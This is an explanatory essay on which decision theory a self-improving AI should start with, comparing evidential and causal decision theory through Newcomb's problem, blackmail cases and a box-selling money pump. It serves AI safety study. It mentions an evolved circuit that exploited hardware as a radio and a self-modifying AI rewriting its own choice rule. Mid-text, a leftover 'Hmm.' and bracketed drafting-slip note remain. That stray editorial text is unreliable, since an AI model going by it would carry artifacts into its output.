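# Choosing the starting decision theory of a self-improving AI

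## What a decision theory is and why a self-improving AI starts with one

Friendly AI is Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a very capable artificial intelligence built so that its effects are good for humanity. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), from the Singularity Institute, a research organisation he co-founded, describes it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans. Yudkowsky also coined the term seed AI for the first version of an AI that is to improve its own design repeatedly without human help. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) notes that computer scientists have wanted software that improves itself since their field began. *Seed AI*, a wiki entry on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, describes a program that rewrites its own source code, probably starts out below human intelligence,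 and passes it after many rounds of changes.

A self-improving AI is always choosing between options, such as whether to replace its search routine, test a change for an hour before installing it, or ask its programmers before going ahead. It needs a rule for comparing these options before it makes its first improvement, because without one it can't judge whether a change is an improvement. That rule is a decision theory, which ranks an agent's options, given its beliefs and preferences, by what would happen if the agent took each one. The rule is part of the AI's source code, so the AI can rewrite it too.

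A designer gives an AI preferences, beliefs and a decision theory, which are easy to confuse. Preferences rank outcomes, usually by giving each a number called its utility. Beliefs assign probabilities to the ways the world might be. The decision theory uses both to rank acts. For example, a program that trades shares for a client might pursue trading volume instead of profit if it had bad preferences, and would misjudge prices if it had bad beliefs. With a bad decision theory, it could have the right preferences and all the relevant facts and still lose money to anyone who understood how it chooses.

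### The gap in "maximise expected utility"

The usual way to combine preferences with beliefs is to maximise expected utility. For each possible act, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome the act might have by its probability and adds up the products. It then takes the act with the highest total.

The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass her exam or fail it, so she should not study. She ignores that studying raises her chance of passing. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives numbers for the same case. The student is 90% confident of passing if she studies and 20% confident if she has fun instead. If she studies, passing is worth 1 to her and failing −8. If she has fun, passing is worth 5 and failing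 −2. The expected utility of studying is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

Everything now hangs on the word "if". Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, write the general formula with a placeholder:

Expected utility of a = Σ U(o) × P(a ↪ o)

Here U(o) is the utility of outcome o, the sum runs over all outcomes, and the hooked arrow means "if the agent did a, o would result". The formula doesn't specify how to interpret the arrow, so two people who agree on every utility and every fact can still compute different totals because they imagine the act differently.

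*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) shows why the difficulty is fundamental for a machine. Suppose a deterministic program in a deterministic environment has two possible acts, and its code, run on its present input, will return the first. To compare the two, it must work out what would happen if it took the second. But no correct run of that code on that input ever returns the second act, so a complete and accurate description of the world rules it out. The program has to reason about a situation that its own code makes impossible, and a programmer has to specify which facts to change along with the act and which to leave alone. People rarely notice that they make this choice when they deliberate, because in everyday cases every sensible way of making it gives the same answer.

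### Two ways of filling it

Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks an act by the outcome the agent would expect on learning that it had taken the act. The arrow becomes an ordinary conditional probability:

EDT value of a = Σ U(o) × P(o | a)

Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks an act by the outcomes it would cause, holding fixed everything it does not affect causally:

CDT value of a = Σ U(o) × P(o | do(a))

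The do-operator comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It works on a causal graph, a diagram with a node for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its effects. Computing do(a) means setting the agent's action node to a, deleting the arrows to it from its causes, and recalculating the probabilities of the variables downstream, while leaving all other probabilities unchanged.

Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the difference with an agent who may pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. Suppose we learn that she took the $1. She is sensible, so she probably had a good reason, and perhaps a man nearby is buying $1 bills for $1,000. Conditioning on the act makes such explanations more likely. The do-operator treats the act as independent of her reasons for it, so taking the $1 leaves her $99 worse off than taking the $100.

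Both formulas are hard to apply to the deterministic program. A conditional probability P(o | a) is P(o and a) divided by P(a), and if the program predicts with certainty that it won't take a, the divisor is zero. A designer can keep the program artificially uncertain about its own choice, but Soares and Fallenstein find that unsatisfactory. CDT avoids the division but needs a causal graph in which the act is a single node, whereas a great many transistors jointly produce a machine's act.

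In most decisions, the choice of formula doesn't change the answer. The two formulas agree whenever the act is correlated only with things it causes, as studying is with passing, but they can give different answers when the act is correlated with something it doesn't cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard example in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only box B. Earlier, a predictor whose past forecasts were 99% accurate predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in box B only if she expected the agent to take only that box, and then she left.

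| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let utility equal dollars. An agent that follows EDT treats her own choice as evidence about the forecast. If she takes one box, the million is there with probability 0.99, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. If she takes both, the million is there with probability 0.01, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares print $999,000 for the first figure in one passage, which is a slip; their later calculation has $990,000.)

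An agent that follows CDT computes the expected payoffs of do(one box) and do(both boxes). The forecast was made before the act, so the act can't affect it, and the probability p that box B is full is the same in both calculations. One-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which simplifies to p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. This is $1,000 more than one-boxing for any p, so the agent takes both boxes. A predictor who can follow this reasoning leaves box B empty, and the agent typically gets $1,000.

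EDT would still favour one box if the predictor were much less than 99% accurate. With these prizes, and a predictor equally reliable about both kinds of agent, any accuracy above 50.05% is enough.

Philosophers have argued about the right choice for over 50 years, and Schwarz sees no consensus in sight. His best argument for taking both boxes involves an imaginary friend who has seen inside box B and wants the agent to get as much money as possible. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full, so the agent already knows what a well-informed adviser would recommend and may as well do it. One-boxers answer that nearly everyone who took one box left rich. Causal decision theorists reply that one-boxers were given better options and did not choose better among them. Similarly, people in business class are richer than people in economy, but their seats didn't make them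 rich.

For somebody writing an agent's code, I think the more useful fact is one that both camps accept, though it gets less attention. Hmm.

[Drafting slip: the paragraph directly above should be deleted. The next one replaces it.]

A designer can set much of this dispute aside because she acts before the predictor does. Even causal decision theorists accept that an agent who can commit to taking only box B before the prediction is made should do so, because the commitment causes the predictor to fill that box. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a position on which it is rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box, even though one-boxing itself is not rational. Writing an agent's code means choosing its dispositions. It is still hard to find a general rule that gives the agent this profitable disposition without producing absurd choices elsewhere.

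### Why predictors matter for software

Nobody can scan a human brain well enough to make the kind of prediction Newcomb's problem requires, but software is easier to predict. An exact copy of a deterministic program returns the same output when given the same input, so anyone who has the code and can guess the input can run a copy to see what the original will do. Someone who can't run the code may still be able to work out its output by reading it. If the program uses randomness, a single choice is harder to predict, but a reader of the code still learns the odds.

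A predictor here is anyone who acts on a forecast of the agent's choice, and need not be hostile or superhuman. Soares and Fallenstein describe an AI dealing with its own programmers, who know its inner workings and can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. That accuracy is enough to make the situation Newcomblike, meaning that the outcome depends both on the act and on something correlated with the act but not caused by it. A developer who tests a copy of the system and uses the result to decide whether to release it is also a predictor.

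### How the question reached AI research

The Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), began with the wider problem of an AI's goals. *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design features that a benevolent AI would need. By October 2004, the AI's rule for making choices had also become a concern. In a mailing-list thread called *A difficulty with AI reflectivity*, participants discussed a self-rewriting design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, which changes its code only after proving from built-in axioms that the change is useful. One participant objected that the axioms might contain bugs that the AI could never fix. Another replied that this was "the entire problem of Friendly AI in a nutshell" and that, as far as they knew, expected utility for an agent reasoning about itself was unsolved.

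Newcomb's problem entered the public argument in January 2008 with Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He observed that an AI that takes both boxes will rewrite itself to take one if it considers in advance that it might face the problem, because access to its own source code lets it commit itself easily. If it expects Newcomblike problems but doesn't know their exact form, it needs a generally suitable disposition, which somebody has to specify. Yudkowsky wrote that he had worked out a theory but that explaining it would take a small book, which he had shelved. When the economist Robin Hanson pointed out that game theorists treat conflicts between an agent's earlier and later choices as a feature of the game, Yudkowsky replied that he had to build an AI out of the theory.

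Others spent the following year guessing at the unpublished theory. In 2009 the cryptographer Wei Dai posted his own proposal, then asked why Yudkowsky hadn't said earlier that his theory was mainly about logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what a known computation will return). Dai complained that this would have saved people a lot of time. *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* opens by quoting Dai's question. Yudkowsky answered that he had been saving the idea for a doctoral thesis or some other publication. He had also been using the problem to test would-be AI researchers. He showed them Newcomblike problems, explained why the classical solution fails for a self-modifying AI, and asked them to solve a friendly AI problem he knew was solvable.

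Soares and Fallenstein later argued for this research in a MIRI technical report, starting from the limits of testing. They cite a genetic algorithm that would have evolved an oscillating circuit on a simulated circuit board. On real hardware, it instead turned the circuit tracks into a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. A system more capable than its programmers will meet situations that no test covered, so the programmers need to understand why its way of choosing should work there. They argue that someone who can't define the best decision even in theory is probably not ready to build approximations to it. This is a reasonable argument for doing the research, but it doesn't show that a complete theory must come first, and they discuss the possibility that none will be ready in time.

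The choice of decision theory matters more for a seed AI, but a seed AI may also offer a way to avoid making it. Its designers hope to leave most of the work to the system, so they concentrate on what LessWrong calls "adequate starting conditions". In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom likewise asks whether people could engineer a seed AI's initial conditions so that they last through its later development. A system that learns soundly from evidence will correct some initial mistakes, such as a false belief about share prices, without anyone's help. Mistaken preferences are much more dangerous, because the system judges any proposed change to its preferences by the preferences it already has.

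It is less clear whether a self-improving AI would correct a mistaken decision theory. The system may well notice that its rule loses money, and some researchers expect a capable AI to fix the fault unaided. But it would use the faulty rule to compare possible fixes, so it might choose a new rule that its designers would not have picked. Before switching the system on, the designers have to work out which parts of its decision-making must be right from the start and which it can be trusted to correct later.

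## How evidential decision theory goes wrong and what would prevent it

An agent that follows evidential decision theory (an EDT agent) can reject a helpful act because the act is also a sign of something bad. The theory still looks like a reasonable starting point for a seed AI, because an EDT agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem and usually gets the million, and its designers don't have to supply a causal graph.

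### The chewing-gum case

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, imagines a study which finds that people who chew gum are far more likely than others to die of throat abscesses. A second study then finds a gene, CGTA, that makes people susceptible to abscesses and also makes them chew gum. The gum itself protects them, because the saliva it produces can kill the bacteria responsible. The death rates are as follows:

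| | Chews gum | Doesn't chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| Has the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Lacks the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing lowers the death rate in both rows. What an EDT agent does also depends on how common the gene is among chewers and non-chewers. Yudkowsky's overall death rates, 90% for chewers and 10% for everyone else, don't fit his table: no mixture of 89% and 8% reaches 90%, and no mixture of 99% and 11% gets as low as 10%. Suppose instead that 95% of chewers and 5% of non-chewers have the gene:

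Chewers: 0.95 × 89% + 0.05 × 8% = 84.95%

Non-chewers: 0.05 × 99% + 0.95 × 11% = 15.4%

An EDT agent that knows only these statistics refuses the gum, because it estimates an 84.95% chance of death given that it chews and a 15.4% chance given that it doesn't. But refusing gum can't change whether the agent has the gene. Refusing only adds ten percentage points to its risk of death if it has the gene, or three if it doesn't. A CDT agent uses the same probability of having the gene for both acts. If half of all people have it, the agent computes a 48.5% risk for chewing and 55% for not chewing, so it chews.

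Philosophers more often tell this story about smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky switched to gum because smoking really does cause cancer, and people tend to let real-world knowledge override the stipulations of a puzzle.

A machine could face the same problem. Suppose a manufacturing fault makes some computers overheat and also makes their software request extra cooling. Cooling helps every computer, but an EDT agent that had seen the failure statistics might not request it, because a request is evidence of the fault. A tester could check for this by giving the agent a table like the one above and changing only how strongly the act is correlated with the hidden condition. If the agent's choice changes, it is basing that choice partly on what the act indicates about the condition.

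### The tickle defence

In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that an EDT agent with enough self-knowledge would chew the gum. The gene affects the agent's choice by giving it a desire for gum, and the agent can notice this desire (the "tickle") before it acts. The desire is evidence of the gene, and once the agent has taken it into account, chewing provides no further evidence. The agent therefore gives the gene the same probability, q, whether or not it chews. Its risk is 0.89q + 0.08(1 − q) if it chews and 0.99q + 0.11(1 − q) if it doesn't, so chewing is safer for every q.

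Some influences on a choice don't produce a desire that the agent can notice. Eells therefore developed a more general version, the metatickle defence, in which the evidence is the agent's knowledge of its own beliefs and preferences. He assumed that a hidden cause can influence a rational agent's choice only through those beliefs and preferences. The agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence, reconsiders, and repeats this until its decision stops changing, though Yudkowsky points out that this may never happen.

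He also points out that Eells expected such an agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. If the agent already knows everything about itself that the predictor used, taking one box is no further evidence that the million is there. So the self-knowledge that lets the agent chew gum would also lead it to miss out on the million, and getting the million was a main reason for choosing EDT.

This makes the tickle defence awkward for evidentialists who want to get the million in Newcomb's problem. *Evidence, decision and causality* (Ahmed, 2014) defends EDT by arguing that an option's value as evidence matters more than its causal role. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) lists Ahmed among the critics of the tickle defence. An evidentialist who rejects the defence needs another answer to the gum case.

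Huttegger examines whether introspection would lead an EDT agent to take both boxes. He starts from a model by the philosopher Brian Skyrms, in which the agent becomes steadily more confident that it will choose whichever act has the higher EDT value. As it grows more certain of either act, it learns more about its motives, so the act gives it less evidence about what is in the box. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, one-boxing has the higher value only while it raises the probability of the million by more than 0.1 percentage points compared with two-boxing. An agent that starts undecided leans further towards one box until the difference shrinks to 0.1 points. The two acts are then tied and it stops deliberating, nearly but not completely sure that it will take one box. An agent that starts nearly certain of taking both boxes ends up taking both. Eells's result therefore holds in Skyrms's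 model only for some starting points.

Huttegger objects that the agent has no reason to stop at a tie. Its act still carries some information about the box, so it has more to discover about itself. In his own model, the agent keeps examining its motives, the remaining correlation disappears, and from practically any starting point it becomes certain that it will take both boxes. This requires what he calls integrity, meaning that the agent's choice depends only on its beliefs, its preferences and a decision rule it regards as correct. The defence can fail for an agent that believes something else also influences its choices.

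So a designer who relied on the tickle defence would have to give the agent access to the probabilities and utilities it actually uses, and make it keep deliberating after a tie. Both seem feasible in a program that stores these numbers explicitly. She would also have to ensure that nothing else affects its choices, which is much harder. A rounding error, a hardware fault or a quirk of the search routine could change a decision without appearing among the agent's beliefs or preferences. Huttegger accepts that the correlation can survive if the predictor knows more about how the agent decides than the agent does. A predictor with the source code and a faster computer could easily be in that position.

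The philosopher David Lewis had already objected that the defence works only for fully rational agents, and only if full rationality includes self-knowledge. He argued that a decision theory should also guide partly rational agents. Huttegger replies that the fair comparison is between the best versions of each theory. That is a good answer in a debate about rationality, but a designer needs a rule that works in the machine she can build.

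### Acts the agent is sure it won't take

Greater self-knowledge also creates a problem, because an agent that can predict its own choice gives every other act probability zero, which leaves the EDT values of those acts undefined. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, avoid this by requiring the agent's model to give every available act a positive probability. Their agent follows a deterministic plan, but its model treats its acts as uncertain. They accept this mismatch and assume that the model is accurate in the ways that matter.

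Giving an act a tiny positive probability can still mislead the agent. Soares and Fallenstein describe an agent that is almost certain to take an inferior act and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had struck its circuits. When it supposes that it takes the best act, it concludes that it is damaged and would pay a large sum for a reset. Suppose the best act is worth 10, the inferior act is worth 8, and the reset costs 5. The best act then appears to be worth 10 − 5 = 5, so the agent takes the inferior one, just as it expected to. The best act doesn't cause the damage, but the agent subtracts the cost of the reset because damage is the most likely explanation for its taking that act.

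A designer might have the agent act at random once in every thousand decisions. A random draw would then be a likelier explanation for an unusual act than a cosmic ray, so the agent would expect almost no repair bill from such an act. But this fix can keep the agent taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Suppose it expects to take both unless the random draw makes it take one, and the predictor can't foresee the draw. Taking one box would then be no evidence that the million is there, so the agent would still take both. A tester can detect either problem by asking what the agent would believe about itself, supposing it took each act. If, for one option, it would believe that it was broken or that the random draw chose the act, it isn't comparing the options on their merits.

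### Evidential Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein designed a case that they say Eells's defence doesn't cover. They call it Evidential Blackmail, and later writers call it XOR blackmail. An AI has grown rich by trading shares. It has heard rumours about the head of a company it invests in, and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million. A researcher known for her honesty has the AI's source code, can predict its responses perfectly, and has found out whether there is a scandal. She sends the AI a message asking for $100 million, but only if exactly one of these statements is true: there is a scandal, or the AI will pay when it gets the message. (XOR is short for "exclusive or", meaning one or the other but not both.) The message explains the whole procedure.

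An EDT agent that receives the message reasons that if it pays, there is no scandal and it loses $100 million. If it refuses, there is a scandal and it loses $150 million. So it pays, although the payment can't affect whether a scandal has occurred. The table shows what happens to each kind of agent:

| | No scandal (99.6%) | Scandal (0.4%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent that would pay | Gets the message, pays $100m | No message, loses $150m | $100.2m |
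| Agent that would refuse | No message, loses nothing | Gets the message, loses $150m | $0.6m |

Both kinds of agent suffer the scandal equally often. The agent that would pay also loses $100 million nearly every time there is no scandal, because the researcher knows it will pay and writes to it. A CDT agent refuses, since paying doesn't affect the scandal.

The researcher has to be extremely accurate for this to work. Suppose she is equally reliable about agents that would pay and agents that would refuse, and her errors have nothing to do with the scandal. At 99% accuracy, if the agent received the message and refused, the probability of a scandal would be only about 28%, because scandals are so rare that a wrong prediction is the more likely explanation for the message. Refusing would then cost the agent about $43 million in expectation, so even an EDT agent would refuse. It starts paying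 when her accuracy passes about 99.8%. A human predictor would struggle to be that accurate, but someone who can run an exact copy of the program on the same message might well be. Keeping the source code secret would therefore help for as long as it stayed secret.

The tickle defence doesn't seem to help because no hidden cause links paying to the scandal. Before the message arrives, the chance of a scandal is 0.4% for both kinds of agent. The message creates the correlation because its arrival rules out two of the four combinations of scandal and payment. If the researcher is never wrong about the act itself, refusing after the message arrives means there is certainly a scandal, whatever the agent knows about its motives.

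An evidentialist could answer that the researcher works out the act from the code rather than foreseeing it directly. Suppose the agent knows that its code will make it refuse. When the message arrives, it can infer that there is a scandal. If some fault made it pay anyway, paying would be no evidence against the scandal and would only add $100 million to its losses, so it is content to refuse. If it knew that its code would make it pay, it would infer that there is no scandal and would want to keep its money. Refusing is therefore the only decision such an agent would stick with. This looks like a workable extension of Eells's idea, but the agent must know what its code does before it has finished deciding, and must still be able to consider doing something else. That brings back the difficulty with acts of zero or tiny probability.

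Another possible reply is to compare only agents that receive the message. Among these, those that pay lose $100 million and those that refuse lose $150 million, so paying seems better.

### Which agents to compare

Evidentialists like to ask causal decision theorists "Why ain'cha rich?", because one-boxers predictably do better in Newcomb's problem. But *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) describes a series of bets in which the EDT agent predictably ends up poorer than the CDT agent.

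Mary, an EDT agent, has to bet on a long series of baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees win 90% of the time. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. With no further information, she would bet on the Yankees and make 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 per game on average. But before each bet, a perfect predictor tells her whether she will win it. If she hears that she will win, she expects to win $2 by betting on the Red Sox or $1 by betting on the Yankees. If she hears that she will lose, she expects to lose $1 by betting on the Red Sox or $2 by betting on the Yankees. She therefore bets on the Red Sox either way and loses $0.70 per game on average.

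A CDT agent who treats the game's result as the thing he can't affect keeps betting on the Yankees and makes $0.70 per game. Arntzenius notes that this assumes the agent has no opinion about which bet he will place. If he knew that he always bets on the Yankees and heard that he was about to lose, he could infer that the Red Sox would win.

Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain’cha rich?”*, argue that the example is subtly incoherent, drawing on the philosopher Michael Dummett's account of when someone can coherently believe that a present act affects the past. They also argue that Arntzenius averages the winnings over the wrong population of acts. Among bets that follow the announcement of a win, those on the Red Sox earn $2 and those on the Yankees earn $1. Among bets that follow the announcement of a loss, those on the Red Sox again do better by $1. Yankees bets do better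 on average only if both groups are pooled, and Mary always knows which group she is in.

There is still no agreed rule about which comparisons are fair. *Riches and Rationality*, by Gallow, presents the dispute as a dialogue. The one-boxer thinks long-run riches are evidence of rationality if people face the same choice repeatedly, and the two-boxer objects that the people being compared had different opportunities. Arntzenius doesn't think riches settle the matter either way. He imagines a Newcomb's problem in which the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. EDT and CDT agents both take everything they see, so the predictor leaves them only the small prize. People who would leave the small prize behind even when they can see the large one end up richer, but Arntzenius calls them insane.

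A designer has less reason to compare agents only after they have heard an announcement or received a message, because she chooses the program before then and is responsible for everything it goes on to do. Judged from the time of her choice, Mary's rule costs $1.40 per game compared with betting on the Yankees, and an AI that would pay the blackmailer costs $99.6 million more than one that would refuse. The same standard favours EDT in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, so a designer who uses it against EDT elsewhere has to accept that result too. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, also thinks that each theory has cases on its side, though he counts Newcomb's problem in favour of CDT, and he proposes a new account meant to get all the cases right.

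### Unwelcome information and sequences of acts

Mary would do better if she couldn't hear the announcements. She can work this out in advance, so she should be willing to pay up to $1.40 per game for earplugs. Everitt and colleagues find the same aversion to information in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. Once it has seen the contents, even an EDT agent takes both boxes. With a 99% accurate predictor, an EDT agent that judges one step at a time expects $501,000 if it looks and $990,000 if it doesn't, so it keeps the box closed.

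Arntzenius considers this kind of foreseeable change of mind irrational. If a friend with the same beliefs and preferences learned something relevant and could tell you only what to do, you would follow the advice, and you should trust your better-informed future self in the same way. An EDT agent can know in advance that it will disagree with its better-informed self, whatever it learns. Lewis complained that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational". In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) think he was right, but that Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, since other decision theories agree with EDT about that problem. For a tester, the warning sign is that an agent turns down free, relevant information or pays to avoid it.

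A seed AI makes many choices in a row, and EDT alone doesn't fully specify how it should make them. Everitt and colleagues show that EDT has two natural extensions to sequences of acts. An action-evidential agent treats only its next act as evidence about the world, while a policy-evidential agent treats its whole plan as evidence, including what it would do in situations that may never arise. CDT has only one such extension, because a CDT agent doesn't treat its own future acts as evidence about anything hidden.

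Their example involves a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. The agent has a 50% chance of being infected, and untreated infection lowers its utility by 10. It can see a doctor, who would remove the parasite, but the visit lowers its utility by 4. If it skips the visit, it may meet a kitten, and petting the kitten raises its utility by 1. In the agent's model, infected agents that meet a kitten pet it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. An EDT agent would leave the kitten alone whether or not it is infected, because petting is a sign of infection.

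The two kinds of agent disagree about whether to see the doctor. The action-evidential agent values staying away at −4.29, so it pays the 4 units to go. Before any kitten has appeared, the policy-evidential agent already counts its plan not to pet one as evidence that it is healthy. It therefore values staying away at −3.55 and keeps its money.

The second figure depends on a formality in the model. When the agent meets no kitten, it performs a meaningless second act, and the calculation gives the planned version of this act a probability of one half. If that probability were 1, the policy-evidential agent would value staying away at −5.12 and would see the doctor too. A designer who chose the policy-evidential version would have to watch for such formalities, because they could change what the agent does.

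Neither version protects the AI from the blackmailer. Both update on the message when it arrives and then expect a scandal if they refuse. An EDT agent that chose a policy before any message arrived, and kept to it, would refuse, because it would expect to lose $100.2 million with a policy of paying and only $0.6 million with a policy of refusing.

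## How causal decision theory goes wrong and what would prevent it

An agent that follows causal decision theory (a CDT agent) chews the gum and refuses to pay in Evidential Blackmail, because it ignores any link between its act and things the act doesn't cause. Soares and Fallenstein call CDT the academic standard and point out that economists, statisticians and the builders of many narrow AI systems already reason this way. The agent goes wrong when the link it ignores exists because someone else knows how it chooses.

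### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both get more if they cooperate than if they defect. Soares and Fallenstein use these payoffs, with the agent's own listed first:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
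| Agent defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose the opponent is an exact copy of the agent, running the same deterministic code on the same input, and both know it. Their moves can't differ, so they will either get 2 each or 1 each. A CDT agent still treats the copy's move as fixed, because neither program can affect the other. If p is the probability that the copy cooperates, cooperating is worth 2p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p, and defecting is worth 3p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is worth more for every p, so the agent and its copy both defect and get 1 each.

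The philosophers Gibbard, Harper, Lewis and Joyce, who helped develop CDT, all think it is rational to defect here. Soares and Fallenstein agree only when an engineer can rewrite one of the programs after the copying. The engineer should then make that program defect, since the other won't change with it. But they think an engineer writing the code that both programs will run should make them cooperate.

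The copy doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the opponent makes the same move as the agent with probability q, whichever move that is:

Expected payoff given cooperation: 2q + 0 × (1 − q) = 2q

Expected payoff given defection: 1 × q + 3 × (1 − q) = 3 − 2q

Cooperating has a higher expected payoff than defecting when q is above 0.75. When q is 0.9, agents that cooperate average 1.8 and agents that defect average 1.2. A CDT agent defects anyway, because q doesn't appear in its calculation.

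A designer can remove some of these dilemmas by changing what the copies want. If each copy cared about the sum of the two payoffs, it would value cooperating at 4p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + p and defecting at 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so even CDT agents would cooperate. This works for copies whose preferences one designer controls. It helps less when an AI has to deal with a rival's system, or with anyone else who can predict it and wants something different.

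### Counterfactual Blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein reuse the share-trading AI and the researcher from Evidential Blackmail. The researcher can predict the AI perfectly from its source code. This time she has written a virus that would crash the market and cost her and the AI at least $150 million each. The virus stays dormant for a day after its release, then activates unless the AI pays $100 million. She dislikes risk, so she releases it only if she is nearly certain the AI will pay.

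A CDT agent that finds the virus already released compares losing $100 million with losing $150 million, and pays. The researcher can work this out from the code, so she releases the virus. If she saw from the code that the AI would refuse, she would not release it, because she would lose $150 million and gain nothing. An EDT agent also takes the release as given and pays, so it is no safer. Paying does prevent a loss here, unlike in Evidential Blackmail. The agent judges that effect correctly, but it attracts the threat by being the kind of program that pays.

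Evidential Blackmail worked only when the blackmailer was about 99.8% accurate, but this threat is a problem at much lower accuracy. Suppose the researcher predicts both payers and refusers with accuracy a, and releases the virus whenever she expects payment. An AI that would pay loses 100a million dollars on average, and one that would refuse loses 150(1 − a) million. The refuser loses less once a exceeds 0.6. At 90% accuracy, the payer loses $90 million on average and the refuser loses $15 million.

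A tester can look for this weakness by asking the agent to choose its response before any threat exists and again after one arrives. A CDT agent that can't bind itself to its first choice will choose to refuse, then pay once the threat arrives. It would commit itself in advance if it could, though it may not if the blackmailer already has its original code, as in a variant called Retro Blackmail.

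### Selling empty boxes to a CDT agent

In both cases so far, a causalist can say that other people's choices put the agent in a bad position and that the agent then chose the best option it had. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents a case in which the agent could walk away without losing anything but still chooses an option that loses money.

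A seller offers a buyer two boxes at $1 each, and he may buy one or neither. The day before, she put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy neither, both boxes contain $3. Her forecasts are right 75% of the time, and they both know this.

Whichever box the buyer takes, it holds $3 with probability 0.25, so on average he gets 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25. An EDT agent sees this and declines. A CDT agent works with the probabilities he had before choosing. Let p₁ and p₂ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy box 1 or box 2, and p₀ his probability that she expected him to buy neither:

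Probability that box 1 is full: p₀ + p₂

Probability that box 2 is full: p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, since p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1, so at least one of them must be a half or more. Buying the corresponding box seems to be worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so the CDT agent buys it. Once he has paid, he can treat his purchase as evidence like any other fact, and he agrees with the seller that the box is probably empty.

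The seller doesn't need to be very good at predicting. If she were right only 55% of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would value one of them at $1.05 or more, but he would find the money only 45% of the time, so he would get about $0.95 on average. Many people are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds of rock-paper-scissors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

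The seller makes a profit, so people have a reason to set up such offers wherever they expect to find CDT agents. Newcomb's predictor, by contrast, gives money away for no obvious reason, so a designer might hope that her AI never meets one.

Oesterheld and Conitzer also turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her forecast on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. The buyer can't bind himself to decline on Tuesday, and on Monday he treats his Tuesday choice as an event to forecast. He expects to buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays the $0.20. He could have declined both offers and kept all his money. Philosophers call a set of deals that together guarantee a loss a Dutch book.

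An agent can reasonably change its plans if something has happened since it made them. A CDT agent can influence Newcomb's predictor by committing to one box before she makes her forecast, but not afterwards. Nothing like that happens between Monday and Tuesday here. Even an EDT agent would pay on Monday if it knew it would use CDT on Tuesday, so the mistake is in how the agent chooses on Tuesday. A tester would see the agent pay to avoid an offer it could decline for free.

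### Acts the agent regrets as soon as it chooses them

Egan (2005), in *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory*, finds a similar fault in cases with no predictor. Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button, and he would much rather live among psychopaths than die. Before he has decided, he thinks he is probably not a psychopath. Under CDT, he should therefore press the button. Egan considers pressing it irrational and reports that nearly everyone agrees. A program would face the same choice if it could order the deletion of every faulty copy of itself, but only a faulty copy would give that order.

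In Egan's other main case, Mary is deciding whether to shoot Alfred. Egan makes a hit worth 10 to her, a miss −10 and not shooting 0. She is a good shot, but she knows about a brain lesion that causes both murder attempts and bad aim at the critical moment. Egan requires only that she thinks a shot would probably hit, but also thinks that if she does in fact shoot, she will probably miss.

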